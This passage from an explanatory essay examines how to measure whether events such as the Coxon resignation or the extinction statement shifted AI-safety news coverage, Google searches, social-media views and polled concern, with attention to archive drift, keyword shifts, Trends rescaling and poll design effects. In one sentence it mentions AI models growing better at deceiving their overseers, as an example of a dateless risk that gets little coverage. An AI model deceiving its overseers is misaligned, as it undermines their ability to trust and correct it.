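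The team also replaced Media Cloud's software, switching off the old system in December 2023, and finished reprocessing the historical archive in September 2025. Researchers therefore can't safely extend a series downloaded in 2022 with data from the new system.

Commercial news databases can also return different results for the same search over time. *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases* repeated identical searches on Factiva and Nexis Uni, two databases that universities commonly license, between February and October 2019. The results usually changed by less than 1% from week to week, but Factiva once nearly doubled the number of AP stories it returned. In another project, Nexis Uni had stopped recognising "AFP" as an abbreviation for Agence France-Presse, and the researchers found 25 more military incidents after recovering the missing articles. A search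 for AI safety stories could fail in the same way without displaying an error.

Two further problems make old coverage look thinner than it was and so exaggerate later growth. Of the 21 news organisations in a study published by the Columbia Journalism Review, based on interviews from 2018 and 2019, 19 were taking no steps to preserve what they put online. Edy, Althaus and Phalen also found that abstracts, which some researchers search instead of full articles, are likely to underrepresent emerging topics, and AI safety was one for most of its history.

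The best protection is to download articles for the whole period on one day, from outlets that the archive has collected steadily throughout, and to keep the list of articles. The analyst should then repeat the search in a second archive. *Two Tales of the World* (Kwak and An, 2016) compared GDELT with Event Registry, a rival database, and found that they differed starkly in the number of articles and sources but showed very similar patterns in which countries the news covered. This is a reason to trust relative measures more than totals, although the evidence is a decade old and concerns only geography.

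### Words that change meaning

Journalists can change how they use a query's terms while the query stays fixed. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. From that month on, a search for "AI safety" would have missed many articles about the institute, even if reporters had covered it as before.

A keyword count can also rise because the keyword's meaning has widened. "AI safety" can refer to preventing human extinction or to a filter that keeps children away from adult content. "Alignment" can mean giving an AI system the goals its makers intend or bringing a company's AI policy into line with European rules. "Existential risk" can mean a threat to humanity or, in a column about chatbots, a threat to newspapers. Suppose "AI safety" appears in 100 articles a month before an event, 80 of them about catastrophic risk, and in 200 articles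 a month afterwards, 90 of them about catastrophic risk. The keyword count has doubled, but coverage of catastrophic risk has risen by only an eighth.

A search term can gain a new meaning partway through a series. For *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) searched a television news archive for stories about disasters in Jordan, excluding any that mentioned "Baseball", "Basketball" or "Lewinsky". The last exclusion was presumably for Vernon Jordan, a lawyer who became famous in the Monica Lewinsky scandal of 1998. The archive began in 1968, so that exclusion would have been unnecessary for the first thirty years.

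Journalists can also cover the subject without using any of the usual terms. Ortutay and Sanders wrote of the risk that powerful models "could evade human control and hurt humanity", which clearly describes loss of control but contains none of the three phrases. The photo caption in the Winnipeg Free Press mentions a hearing on "artificial intelligence safety", so a search might find the article only if the database indexed captions.

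The analyst should define AI safety coverage by its content and use keywords only to find candidate articles. Readers or a language model then check a sample of matching articles in each period to catch widened meanings, and a sample of AI articles that didn't match to catch new vocabulary. Plotting each keyword separately also helps. If mentions of "AI safety" double while mentions of "extinction" and "loss of control" stay flat, the phrase "AI safety" has probably changed in meaning or popularity.

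### Counting the event as its own effect

Nearly every article about the Coxon resignation counts as AI safety coverage, so the number of AI safety articles had to rise in September 2026. That rise alone can't show that journalists became more interested in anything except the resignation. People who claim that an event changed the conversation usually mean that reporters wrote more about other safety topics, such as tests, accidents or legislation, than they otherwise would have.

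The obvious fix is to exclude articles that name the event. For the resignation, the end of the query could be:

`NOT (Coxon OR (Anthropic AND (resign* OR quit)))`

The second part is necessary because some writers don't use the name prominently. Neither Stanciuc's headline about an Anthropic researcher quitting nor Lambert's about "one resignation" contains it. For the pause letter, the exclusion might be:

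`NOT ("Future of Life Institute" OR "open letter" OR "six-month pause")`

These terms are cruder because "open letter" would also remove articles about unrelated letters, and the Future of Life Institute was already in the news before March 2023. The analyst must therefore apply the same exclusion to the baseline, and can check how many articles it removes there.

Excluding every article that mentions Coxon can remove too much. A long investigation of AI companies' safety tests might mention Coxon only once, and might never have appeared without the resignation. Sorting the articles into groups is therefore better, as in this invented example.

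| AI safety articles per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about the event | 0 | 220 |
| Mention the event in passing | 0 | 60 |
| Do not mention the event | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

Total coverage has quadrupled. Excluding articles mainly about the event, it has risen by 80%, from 100 to 180. Excluding every article that mentions the event, it has risen by 20%. The wider effect on safety coverage is probably between 20% and 80%, and the fourfold rise mostly measures how big a story the event was.

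Even the 20% isn't a firm minimum. An editor with room for one AI safety article may have run one about Coxon instead of one about something else, which would lower the count in the last group. Articles about an unrelated incident in the same week would raise it.

### Few sources, and hostile ones

A hundred articles can draw on the opinions of the same five people. Reporters on deadline tend to call experts who have given good quotes before, and someone who has issued a famous warning is an obvious choice. The number of articles then overstates how widely the concern has spread.

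Economists' usual measure of this kind of concentration can be applied to quotations. The effective number of sources is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of all the quotations. The same formula works for authors. Bruinsma and colleagues found 11 Swedish opinion pieces on long-term AI risk, four of them by one mathematician. Even if a different person wrote each of the other seven, the effective number of authors is only 1 / [(4/11)² + 7 × (1/11)²], or about 5.3. An analyst should report this figure for the periods before and after an event. If articles triple while the effective number of sources stays at five, coverage has grown without drawing on a wider range of people.

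Articles that attack a warning count as attention, but they aren't a sign that worry is spreading. Lambert's essay on the resignation belongs in the count even though he thought extinction too unlikely to discuss. Some articles report both sides, as Ortutay and Sanders do within a few lines when they describe company leaders calling for a slowdown and President Trump opposing one.

A surge of rebuttals is informative, since people seldom rebut a warning that everyone has ignored. The analyst should therefore keep rebuttals in the count and code each article by whether it endorses the warning, disputes it or does neither. If rebuttals rise from 10 of 100 articles to 120 of 400, total coverage has quadrupled, but coverage other than rebuttals has only about tripled.

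### Competition for space

How much coverage an event gets depends partly on what else happened that day. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. A similar storm in India a year earlier, on a quieter news day, had received both.

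Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this was a general pattern, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19% of them. To find which had made the evening news, the economists searched an archive of network broadcasts for each disaster's country and type, from two days before it to forty days after.

Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so comparing relief for disasters that did and didn't make the news wouldn't isolate the effect of coverage. The study therefore used two factors that changed the chance of coverage without changing the need for help. One was whether the Olympic Games were on. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical evening broadcast gave to its first three items, averaged over the forty days after the disaster. On the day of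 the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those items took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

Disasters got less coverage and less relief when there was more competing news. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure (two standard deviations) cut a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and of relief by 3. The Olympics cut the chance of coverage by about 5 points and of relief by 5 or 6, depending on the controls. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day.

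Dividing the effect on relief by the effect on coverage gives 3/4, meaning that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. With more controls the estimate was 68 points, with a standard error of 25, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 20. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only if little else is happening. The economists thought the average effect across all disasters was unlikely to exceed 16 points, because coverage would not have changed whether most of them received relief.

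A huge story might distract officials directly, whether or not it displaces other news. To address this objection, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the busiest third of observations in each year. The estimate barely moved, though it became much less precise. The World Series, a harmless event, also seemed to reduce coverage and relief, but its effects weren't statistically significant. The case for crowding out is strong, at least for half-hour broadcasts. Competition is probably weaker on a website, which has no fixed length, although its home page still has only one top position.

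For AI safety, the direction of the bias depends on when the other news broke. If a war began the day after a resignation, the resignation would look unimportant. If the war had instead filled the baseline months and then ended, coverage of every other subject could recover, and the resignation would be wrongly credited with the increase in AI safety coverage. The amount of competing news also varies by season. On American evening broadcasts before 2004, news was least crowded in May and June and busier in September and November, though anyone relying on this pattern should check it against current data. The extinction statement came out on 30 May and the Coxon resignation on 8 September, in an election year, so equal coverage of the two might mean that editors found the resignation more newsworthy.

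The remedy is to measure news pressure for the chosen outlets and include it in the model. The measure must exclude the event's own articles, because a very big AI story is itself one of the top three items. Eisensee and Strömberg could almost ignore this problem, because 85% of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. The problem is harder to ignore for a resignation that stays in the news for weeks.

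Covering one event can also make news outlets more likely to cover similar ones. The networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered another of the same type, on a different continent, in the previous three days. After a famous warning about AI, editors may likewise run reports of minor AI failures that they would have ignored a month earlier. The extra reports would reflect a real shift in attention, but they could be mistaken for a rise in the number of failures.

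Some kinds of event get more coverage than others, regardless of how much other news there is. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources and found that disaster coverage was heavily skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme heat. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of making the American evening news. A resignation resembles a volcanic eruption in that it happens on a particular day, and it also centres on a person. A gradual improvement in AI models' ability to deceive their overseers has no such date or central person, so its small share of the news is poor evidence that it matters less.

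There is no standard correction for such preferences. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005), in *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?*, reviewed research on media selection and concluded that the biases are hard to correct largely because they vary between outlets, periods and places. They were criticizing the use of newspapers as a record of events. The problem matters less when researchers are studying editors' choices themselves, but it applies fully when they use those choices to infer what the public cares about.

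### Publication and readership

News counts are still popular for good reasons. Daily counts can separate 8 September from 15 September, which a quarterly poll can't do. Researchers can also count the articles from August 2026 long afterwards, whereas it is too late to poll Americans on how they felt about AI that month. News counts can be cheap, too. Media Cloud is free and adds most articles within about a day, although commercial archives may be expensive. Klimin found one that listed $349.99 a month for access to two years of history and $1,299.99 a month for ten.

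Perhaps the best argument for counting news stories is that policymakers see them too. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a borderline disaster's chance of relief depended on whether it made the news. They suggest that officials may treat coverage as a sign that the public cares, or act quickly because they expect publicity. They couldn't determine which mechanism was at work, or whether public lobbying explained the result instead. A count of the stories officials are likely to see may be more useful for predicting what they will do than a perfect measure of what voters read.

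A news count measures how much outlets published, not how much people read. The AP's poll story carried a "Homepage Showcase" label at Scripps News, appeared in the business section at WGAU, and sat several levels down in the arts and life section of the Winnipeg Free Press. Each copy adds one to the count, however many people read it. If outlets publish 100 safety articles with an average of 10,000 readers, and later 200 with an average of 4,000, the count doubles while total reading falls by a fifth.

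News counts can also understate attention. Bermejo and colleagues note that fewer people now get their news from journalism and more from social media. A newspaper archive would contain none of Coxon's posts on X, however many people saw them. Weighting articles by each outlet's audience, or by their position on the home page, makes the counts a somewhat better measure of attention. Page views for individual articles would be much better, but publishers rarely release them.

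Even page views would not measure what readers believe. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders worried mainly about losing work to self-driving trucks. A reader with the same worry could read the whole article, including its lines about AI escaping human control, and still worry mainly about losing work.

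## Search and social-media data

Search data track public attention more closely than news counts do, because somebody has to type each search. The usual source is Google Trends, a free service that charts how popular search terms have been since 2004. It doesn't show why people searched. Someone who types "AI extinction" may be frightened, amused or doing homework, and Google warns against treating the data as a poll.

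### How Google Trends builds its index

Google Trends does not publish the number of searches. It starts with a sample, because the full set would take too long to process. It filters out repeated searches by the same person within a short time, along with searches that Google's own AI products make internally. It then divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. Finally, as the Google News Initiative's *Google Trends Understanding the Data* explains, it divides each point by the highest point in the chosen window:

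**index = 100 × (term's share of searches that week) / (highest weekly share in the window)**

Because the index divides a term's searches by all searches, it can rise when people search less for other things. If searches for "AI risk" hold steady while total searches fall by 20% over a holiday, the term's share rises by 25%.

Because each value is divided by the series' peak, a new, higher peak lowers every earlier value. In this invented example, an analyst downloads the same series before and after a very large spike in September 2026.

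| Week | Searches per million | Index, downloaded in August 2026 | Index, downloaded in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week in 2022 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Peak in spring 2023 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Ordinary week in 2025 | 2.4 | 12 | 1 |
| Peak in September 2026 | 400 | – | 100 |

The August download shows that ordinary interest tripled between 2022 and 2025. In the October download, that growth is barely visible and spring 2023 is a small bump. An analyst who saw only the later chart might conclude that hardly anyone had searched for AI risk before September 2026. Rounding to whole numbers causes much of this loss of detail. Any new maximum makes the rest of the series coarser, as noted in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014).

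One remedy is to download shorter, overlapping windows and join them. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) built a daily series of more than five years this way, using 45-day overlaps to rescale each piece. If a term averages 40 in the overlap on the earlier chart and 8 on the later one, the analyst multiplies the later chart by five. Errors build up with each join. If each scaling factor is off by about 5%, independently of the others, the end of a series with ten joins will be off by about 16% relative to its start.

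Google is also testing a data feed for programmers that avoids the problem. According to Google (2025), the feed scales its results consistently across requests and goes back 1,800 days. Access is still limited to approved testers, and the window moves forward every day. From about the start of March 2027, it will no longer include the full year before the pause letter, so testers who want that baseline will need to download it before then.

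### Sampling noise and changes of method

Rare terms are noisy because few searches for them end up in the sample. If the sample contains *k* searches for a term, the random error is roughly 1/√*k* of the true value. That is 2% for a term with 2,500 sampled searches and 20% for one with 25. Google doesn't publish *k*, so the practical way to measure the noise is to download the same series several times.

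Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, compared repeated samples of Google Trends data for "GDP Growth" over ten years. Correlations between three samples of the same US series ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. In Brazil they were as low as 0.50, and one sample peaked on a different date from the other two. When they averaged seven samples and compared that average with the average of seven others, the correlation rose to 0.95 in the US and 0.92 in Brazil.

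Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, explain that Google stores each result for 24 hours, so a second download on the same day returns identical numbers and collecting seven samples takes a week. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* recommends repeating the download on different dates and reporting how well the results agree. If a published chart of searches for "AI extinction" is based on one download, its smaller bumps deserve little trust.

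Google reports a zero whenever searches fall below an undisclosed privacy threshold, and it adds random noise to protect users. The noise is most visible for rare terms, where it can produce one-off spikes that don't correspond to real searches. Djorno and colleagues combined related terms into one query to stay above the threshold. For AI safety, an analyst could combine "AI risk", "AI safety" and "AI extinction", but would then be unable to tell which phrase people were searching for more or less often. Adding raw search data made Djorno and colleagues' flu forecasts less accurate, while adding cleaned data improved them.

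Averaging repeated samples can't remove a change in Google's method, because every new sample will reflect it. In July 2022 Google started using a more comprehensive sample for Health Trends, a restricted version of Google Trends for researchers, and applied the change to all data from 1 January 2022. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) compares data for 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded the month before the change and again afterwards. For 2019 to 2021, the old and new versions had a median correlation of about 0.96. For the first months of 2022 it was 0.26, and the new values were generally higher.

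The 2022 figure covers only about 21 weeks, which can lower a correlation by itself, and Myburgh had only one download from before the change. Even so, the break is too large to ignore. Google also lists improvements to the public Trends site in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and Djorno and colleagues found that the number of zeros in their data rose by 40% at the start of 2024. A baseline for spring 2023 should therefore begin no earlier than January 2022. A comparison of spring 2023 with September 2026 spans the apparent 2024 break, which probably matters most for rare terms like these.

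### The unexplained jump of summer 2025

Searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, according to Google Trends, and stayed high for 58 days, until 1 August. On 2 August they dropped back to their earlier path of steady growth. Nobody has established what caused this pattern.

The European Commission's consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems is an unlikely explanation for the searches, although it has been suggested as one. The consultation opened on 6 June, the day after searches jumped, and a six-week consultation would have ended two weeks before they dropped. It was also aimed at specialists, who would have had to search in large numbers every day and then all stop at once.

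Two other explanations are plausible. Google may have changed how it sampled or classified searches, or a program may have been searching automatically. Google filters out most automated searches but sometimes leaves them in to avoid alerting whoever is making them. These checks would help tell the explanations apart.

| Check | Real interest | Change in Google's data | Automated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
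| Start and end | Fast rise, gradual fade | Both can be overnight | Both can be overnight |
| Unrelated terms, such as recipes | No change | Many jump on the same dates | No change |
| Weekends | Usual weekend pattern | Usual weekend pattern | Often no weekend pattern |
| Location | Follows the news | Often many countries at once | Often a few places |
| Wikipedia views and news stories on AI risk | Rise too | No change | No change |

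Checking unrelated search terms is quick and can reveal changes in how Google produces its data. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes how searches for unrelated subjects, from consumer brands to new technologies, surged one October at the same time and in the same pattern. It concluded that Google's sampling or scaling had changed. TickerTrends sells corrected search data, so it has an interest in finding faults, but identical surges in unrelated subjects are hard to explain in any other way.

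The rise in searches for AI safety in the summer of 2025 started and ended abruptly, so it is more likely to be an artefact than real interest. Such an artefact could mislead anyone studying a single event. If a famous researcher had resigned on 4 June 2025, the chart would have shown an immediate and lasting rise in searches, and almost everyone would have attributed it to the resignation.

### Searches for extinction and for present harms

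Researchers can also use search data to test whether attention to one danger crowds out attention to another. In 2023 many critics argued that talk of extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms. An analysis from late 2023 noted that neither the critics nor their opponents had offered much evidence, and looked for some in Google searches from 1 January 2022 onwards.

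It examined searches for 14 subjects: four present harms or related topics, five advocates such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, and five organisations. Its causal model assumed that searches for each subject depended on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and unobserved causes. It also assumed that interest in existential risk depended on general interest in AI and other unobserved causes. The model therefore adjusted for the general boom in AI, which would by itself make all these searches rise together.

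A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with these changes, also in standard deviations:

| Subject | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.5 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The remaining nine estimates, like the one for algorithmic bias, were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The author concluded that interest in existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, with the possible exception of copyright. "AI ethics" is arguably another exception, since its whole interval is also below zero, though the effect is small. People searched for both subjects more after spring 2023 than in the months before, so any displacement only slowed their growth. Copyright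 is also a poor test, because most searches for it have nothing to do with AI.

The model gives the true effects only if the unobserved causes are independent of one another. The author doubted this and called the result weak evidence. For example, a televised hearing on AI could lead viewers to search for both extinction and Timnit Gebru. The model would treat the searches for Gebru as an effect of interest in extinction, which could hide real displacement.

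Interest in existential risk should increase searches for the people best known for warning about it, but the analysis estimated an effect of only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in TIME for AI development to be shut down, and −0.1 for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Since the model barely detected an effect that almost certainly exists, it could easily miss a moderate loss of attention to present harms. The analysis still gives good reason to doubt that extinction talk caused that attention to collapse.

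### Searches for regulation after the extinction statement

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses search data to argue that warnings of extinction don't mobilise the public. It reports "little strong evidence" that the extinction statement and similar warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. It adds that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

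The chart they cite for the claim about regulation plots worldwide searches for "AI extinction", not for regulation, from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, which they attribute to the extinction statement. This suggests that the statement drew attention to AI extinction, at least briefly and from a very low base.

"AI regulation" appears only in another chart, on the same scale as "AI extinction" and "AI suicide". The August 2025 surge in "AI suicide" is so large that it flattens the other lines, as the invented September 2026 spike did above. If searches for "AI regulation" had doubled in June 2023 from 0.2 to 0.4 on that scale, both values would have rounded to zero. The chart shows that no warning produced a surge in regulation searches comparable to the one in "AI suicide", but it can't show whether the extinction statement produced a smaller one. A much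 better test would be to plot "AI regulation" for the spring and summer of 2023 without "AI extinction" and "AI suicide", preferably alongside "AI law" and "AI Act".

The same charts show searches for extinction and regulation rising in August 2025 along with those for suicide. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to news about suicides. That is plausible for regulation, but it is less clear why those stories would lead people to search for extinction. A simultaneous rise in different terms can also come from a change in Google's data, so this rise needs the checks described above.

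### Posts about the pause letter

Social media data record what people say as well as what they look up. Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, studied posts from 15 March to 12 April 2023, about two weeks on each side of 28 March, when the pause letter reached the main news outlets. The posts mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI together with "generative", "LLM" or "large language models". They tracked the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" in these posts and used two programs to score each post's emotional tone.

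Use of the three words rose sharply on 28 March and returned to its earlier pattern the next day. Much of the spike came from reposts of a few influential accounts. Average daily sentiment barely changed, staying between 0.02 and 0.18 on one program and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Jess and Bayhan concluded that the letter had very little influence on sentiment.

The tone scores are too crude to support much of a conclusion. For example, one program rated a post reporting that Italy had banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns as almost neutral (0.047), while the other rated it as strongly negative (−0.681). As with news articles, tone is also a poor guide to what a post says about AI risk.

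The keyword result is more useful, but its search terms were chosen to find technically knowledgeable users, so a post that said "Musk wants to pause AI, and he's right" would not have matched. The baseline was also unusual because it began the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. The one-day spike is therefore good evidence that the letter only briefly changed how these technical users wrote about ChatGPT, but weak evidence about the wider public.

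*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 122,000 conversations from April 2022 to February 2025 in 80 Reddit communities, mostly for artists and other creative people. Most discussion was about how to use AI tools, while discussion of ethics and of what AI can do surged only around high-profile events. The researchers compared the months after each event with the single month before it, which is too short to reveal an existing trend. Monthly totals would also hide a one-day spike like the one on Twitter.

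### View counts

The most quoted figure about the Coxon resignation is the number of views on X (formerly Twitter). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the resignation with two earlier ones over safety and offered reasons for the difference in attention, including public anger about data centres.

| Post | Date | Views | Counting period |
|---|---|---|---|
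| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million | "Within days" |
| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | 48 hours |

On these figures, Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's and about 100 times as many as Sharma's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the views were counted over different periods. But no reasonable adjustment for timing would close gaps this large, so Coxon's post almost certainly appeared on far more screens.

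The number of people who saw the post is much less certain. Each display of the post counts as a view, so one person can produce several by scrolling past it, seeing a repost and opening it later. If each account saw the post four times on average, 100 million views would be 25 million accounts, and some of those would be automated or belong to the same person. Lichtenberg's article goes from 100 million views to "over 100 million accounts", which the figure can't support. Many people who saw the post will not have read it, and X's count doesn't separate them from those who did.

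Reposts, replies and new followers are better signs of attention than views because they require a deliberate act. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views. Comparing that rate with Coxon's would show whether Coxon's audience was more engaged or only larger. The rate at which an account gains followers is more informative than its total, because people who lose interest often don't unfollow.

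View counts from different years are hard to compare because X can change how it chooses which posts to show people. If it began showing users more posts from strangers, popular posts would get more views even if nobody's interests had changed. Comparing each post with others from the same month corrects for this. For example, if the thousandth most viewed post of the month had 3 million views in May 2024 and 12 million in September 2026, Leike's post would have about twice the benchmark for its month and Coxon's about eight times. Coxon's lead would then be about fourfold instead of sixteenfold.

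Such benchmarks have become harder to build. Jess and Bayhan collected their posts through free academic access to Twitter's data, which the company has since withdrawn. Anyone who wanted to repeat their study for September 2026 would have to pay, and might not get a comparable sample. Reddit also introduced charges for its data, which Liu and colleagues included in their list of events that might have altered discussion. Many Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest in June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement. A researcher could easily mistake a fall in Reddit posts about AI that month for a loss of interest in the statement.

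## Measuring public concern and priority with polls

Search and post data cover only people who choose to search or post, so researchers need polls to find out how worried everyone else is. A poll can show that opinion changed only if pollsters asked comparable people the same question before and after the event, and few questions about AI are repeated this way. Our World in Data counts two surveys that YouGov runs twice a year among the few that allow comparisons over time.

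Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the results.

| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
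| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change came between the second and third surveys, which were more than seven months apart. ChatGPT was less than three weeks old at the time of the second survey, and GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out before the third. Any of these could have caused the 14-point rise, as could millions of people trying a chatbot for the first time, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Yearly surveys are too infrequent to show the week, or even the season, in which a change occurred.

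The same problem will affect polling on the Coxon resignation. Pew's latest survey ended ten weeks before it. If the next one takes place in June 2027 and finds that 60% of respondents are more concerned than excited, the resignation will be one of many events that year that could explain the result, including the midterm elections.

The question also doesn't measure how strongly people are concerned. Someone who goes from slightly uneasy to terrified still counts as "more concerned", so worry could have intensified since 2023 even though the line has stayed flat. People aren't mainly worried about catastrophe, either. In Pew's 2025 survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. The largest group, 27% of them, cited the erosion of human abilities and connections, while 17% cited loss of control. That means only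 about one in ten of all adults raised loss of control unprompted. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed these findings in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

### How big a change has to be

Two polls of the same public will differ by chance, because each interviews different people. For a result with share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the standard error of the difference between two polls is:

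**standard error = √(d₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)**

*d* is the design effect, the factor by which the survey's design increases the variance of the result. Most of it usually comes from weighting. If a poll reaches too few young men, the pollster makes each young man's answer count for more, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its report on the first wave, gives a design effect of 1.68, and the report on both waves gives 1.67 for the second. For a result near 50%, the standard error of the change is

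√(1.68 × 0.25/1,330 + 1.67 × 0.25/1,320) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

A change has to be about twice that, or five points, to stand out from chance. An analyst who left out the design effect would set the threshold at 3.8 points and might report a four-point change as a shift.

By this standard, only Americans' views on data centres clearly changed in the four months between the two waves. Opposition to building new ones locally rose from 48.9% to 60.6% (95% confidence interval for the increase, 6.9 to 16.6 points). The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, and the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points. Both changes were well within sampling error.

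Annenberg could also measure change more precisely than most pollsters because 1,241 people took part in both waves. Someone who is pessimistic in February is usually still pessimistic in June, so comparing each person's two answers removes much of the chance variation between samples. This narrowed the interval for data centres from about ±4.8 points to about ±3.6. But answering a long questionnaire about AI in February may lead people to notice AI more by June.

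Even this precision is too low to detect small effects. With a design effect of 1.67, detecting a two-point change near 50% requires about 8,000 people in each poll. If a resignation made one in fifty Americans newly worried, an ordinary poll would probably not detect the change. Long questionnaires create the opposite risk of false positives. Among 40 questions on which opinion has not changed, about two will show a "significant" change by chance.

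Published margins of error aren't always reliable, because some pollsters leave out the design effect. Without it, the margin for a result near 50% is 98/√*n* percentage points. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), a July survey of 963 registered voters, gives a margin of 4.1 points that includes the design effect. The simple formula gives 3.2, which implies a design effect of about 1.7. By contrast, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives a margin of 2.19 points for 2,000 people, which matches the simple formula. With a design effect of 1.7, its true margin would be about 2.9. Readers can do this check on any poll that reports its sample size and margin of error.

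### Five answers to whether AI is moving too fast

Differences in wording and method between polls can easily exceed sampling error. In 2026 several pollsters asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast, but their wording differed. Fox News (2026) asked about the *use* of AI in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) asked whether AI was *advancing* too quickly. YouGov did too, and had asked a similar question three weeks earlier. The AP-NORC poll that Labow reported asked about the *development* of AI technology.

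| Pollster | Field dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (registered voters) | 23–26 January | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, first poll | 9–11 May | 71% | not given | 2% |
| YouGov, second poll | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 25% | 8% |

Treating the "too fast" column as one series produces false trends. Worry would appear to rise by 11 points from January to May and then fall by seven. Because AP-NORC began interviewing 16 days after the Coxon resignation, the resignation would seem to have calmed people. Comparing only the first and last rows would instead show a four-point rise, which is also false.

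YouGov's two results, from polls three weeks apart, differ by six points. Polls of about 1,600 people would seldom differ that much by chance. Opinion may have moved in those three weeks, but the change in wording is a more likely explanation. Results from different companies could differ even more, because companies also recruit and weight their samples differently.

Much of the difference between pollsters' results may come from how they treat people with no opinion. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure, and YouGov's second poll leaves about 12% unaccounted for. In the Fox and AP-NORC polls, only 3% or 4% are unaccounted for, which suggests that those pollsters either didn't offer a "not sure" option or discouraged people from choosing it. Yam explained that Pew often offers "not sure" on AI questions because the subject isn't at the front of most people's minds.

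Among respondents who took a position, 75% in Pew's poll and 74% in YouGov's second poll said "too fast", compared with 66% in AP-NORC's and 63% in Fox's. The Pew and YouGov polls, which had many unsure respondents, gave similar results. So did the AP-NORC and Fox polls, which had few, even though they were eight months apart, with the resignation in between. Perhaps people without a firm view tend to choose a mild answer such as "about right" when they feel they have to answer.

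Party differences could mislead in the same way. In YouGov's second poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. The resignation may have split the parties, but these two polls can't establish that because different pollsters asked different questions.

Analysts who combine election polls handle such differences by estimating each pollster's "house effect", its usual distance from the average, and subtracting it. This requires several results from each pollster on the same question wording. No two of the five results above share both a pollster and a wording, so nobody can separate differences between pollsters from changes over time. The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 20–23 November included a question on whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly.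 If the wording matches, comparing its result with the 65% from the start of June would measure change far better than comparing AP-NORC with Fox.

### Concern and priority

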